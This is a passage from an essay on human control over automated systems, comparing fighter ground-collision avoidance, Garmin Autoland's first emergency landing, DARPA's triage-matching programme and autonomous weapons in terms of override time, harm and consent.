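Pilots resisted Auto GCAS at first. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that opinion had completely reversed within weeks of its introduction, according to AOPA's *Automation Saves Another Pilot*. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system partly because it did not act needlessly and flew the recovery much as they would have. Taiwan plans to install it on all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The US Navy once decided that automating its own warning system would cost too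 much for too little benefit, but it will now install Auto GCAS on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

A car could work in the same way. Its driver would do all the driving, and the software would brake only when an alert driver would already have done so. This would leave him far more decisions than a driverless car does, and he could still choose the cliff if he saw the children in time. But a fighter that pulls up usually has empty air above it, whereas a car that swerves may hit someone else, so the software could safely take over little more than the brakes. The driver could also still make all the ordinary mistakes that lead to emergencies. And Auto GCAS never has to choose between lives, because the manoeuvre that saves the pilot does not normally endanger anyone else.

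### A landing that two pilots left alone

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers on board. Garmin confirmed that this was the first use of its Autoland system in a real emergency, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Once active, Autoland flies to an airport and lands without help from anyone on board.

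The King Air had taken off from Aspen. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the cabin lost pressure rapidly and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland switned itself on, although both pilots were conscious. After some confusion, they left it on because conditions were difficult and watched what it did, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. Nobody was hurt. The operator praised the pilots' "exceptional judgment", according to Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

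Praising the pilots makes sense only if they were still deciding something. Their trouble happened at 23,000 feet, so they had minutes rather than seconds to decide. They also knew how to fly the aircraft and could see what the system was doing. When people in that position leave a machine on, its landing is partly their choice. This is not true of a man asleep in a Level 3 car, who leaves the machine on without deciding anything.

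### A machine matched to a medic

Medics on a battlefield or at a disaster practise triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone at once. Suppose a medic has one unit of blood and two casualties. One will almost certainly die without it and may die anyway. The other is less badly hurt, and the blood would raise his chance of living from fair to very good. Experienced medics can disagree about such a case, so engineers cannot simply train software to give the correct answer.

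In 2022, the American defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called In the Moment, which starts from that disagreement. Its researchers try to match software to a particular person whom others trust, rather than look for the right answer. They first give experienced people difficult cases and use the answers to measure traits that affect their decisions, such as willingness to take risks. They then adjust an algorithm towards the same traits and score how closely its choices agree with the person's. The test of success is whether people are willing to delegate decisions to the algorithm. The programme depends on the claim that people will more readily hand a decision to a machine that decides as they would, or as somebody they trust would.

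Such a machine comes close to Millar's idea of a moral proxy, but it is a proxy for the medic, not the patients. A casualty may get blood from a machine matched to a cautious medic that he would not have got from one matched to a bolder medic. The medic may feel that her values have been respected, but the casualty has reason to ask why his life should depend on whose values the engineers copied. Defenders of delegation make the same complaint about inconsistency against human drivers.

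A medic's willingness to delegate would not answer him. Hüholt and Szech found that delegating can make people feel less responsible, so a medic might hand over the hardest cases to be rid of them. Her agreement shows that she trusts the machine, which is useful to know, but it cannot replace the consent of the wounded.

An override could help, since medics doing triage often have minutes to decide. But the machine is most useful when there are too many casualties for the medics to assess, which is also when nobody has time to check its recommendations. A medic who reviews each one carefully saves little time, but if she approves them at a glance, the machine is really making the decisions, even though she is formally in charge.

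### Weapons and the dignity of the victim

The demand for human control is strongest for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. One argument for it appeals to the victim's dignity. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made it in a 2013 report calling for a pause in the development of such weapons. Roughly, the argument is that a person who is to be killed deliberately is at least owed a decision by another human being who recognises him as human and judges that there is sufficient reason to kill him. On this view, a machine cannot recognise him in that way and treats him as a set of sensor readings, so killing him by machine wrongs him even if he is a lawful target and a soldier would also have fired.

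Critics reply that people rarely receive this recognition in war. Artillery crews shell positions they cannot see, and soldiers may shoot out of panic or hatred. A person may not die with more dignity when killed by someone who despises him. If machines killed fewer civilians, as Arkin hoped, those who survived might think this respected their dignity more than leaving the shooting to humans would have.

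The reply shows that human killing often fails the same standard, but the standard may still be right, since people also condemn soldiers who kill out of hatred. The argument is weakest where it ties dignity to the final moment. A commander who studies a target for a week and then launches an autonomous weapon at it has given the people there more thought than the artillery crew did. The objection applies best when users send a weapon into an area without knowing whom it will find.

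This argument is about protecting the person who is harmed, whereas the argument from disempowerment is about protecting the person who would otherwise have decided. Hardly anyone opposes autonomous weapons because soldiers would lose the chance to choose whom to shoot. In the hillside case, the driver may complain that he lost a decision about his own life, and the children may complain that nobody considered them as individuals before the car hit them. Handing control back to the driver answers neither complaint if he only flinches, though it might answer both if he had time to think.

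The same test applies to an operator who approves targets on a screen. If he has three seconds for each target and the software is usually right, he will probably approve every one. Having a person in the process doesn't help the victim unless that person can examine the case and refuse.

Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the member states asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The states left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

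Much of the disagreement is about what human control requires. An American directive revised in 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise that judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, much as an engineer chooses a car's rule before the car encounters a child.

### Time, harm and consent

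| Case | Time to use an override | Who may be harmed | Who has agreed to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car on the hillside | One or two seconds | The driver and the children | The driver, perhaps without knowing the rule |
| Fighter about to hit the ground | About a second, or none if the pilot is unconscious | Mainly the pilot | The pilot, who knows about the system |
| Aircraft that lands itself | Minutes | Those on board, and possibly people below | The pilots, if they choose to leave it on |
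| Triage | Often minutes, but few medics to spare | The wounded | The medics, but usually not the wounded |
| Autonomous weapon | From seconds to hours | The target and bystanders | The commander, but not the victims |

The fighter pilot has even less time than the driver, yet his case troubles people least. He bears most of the harm, knows what the system will do, and would almost certainly want it to save him, so an override adds little. An override mattered more for the King Air pilots, because they had good reasons either to leave the system on or to fly the aircraft themselves.

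In triage and war, the medic or commander holds the override, not the people who may die. Whether or not she uses it, someone else decides for them. The reason to involve her is that she may notice a mistake and can be held responsible for it. That is a good reason when she has the time and skill to do better than the machine, and researchers can test whether she does.

The driver on the hillside falls between these cases because he risks his own life as well as the children's. Two seconds is too little time for him to use an override for either purpose. He could still settle part of the question about his own life by choosing a setting before the trip. The children are safer if the car brakes at once than if it waits for him. If the car gives him control just before it hits them, the law should not treat him as the driver merely because his hands were on the wheel.
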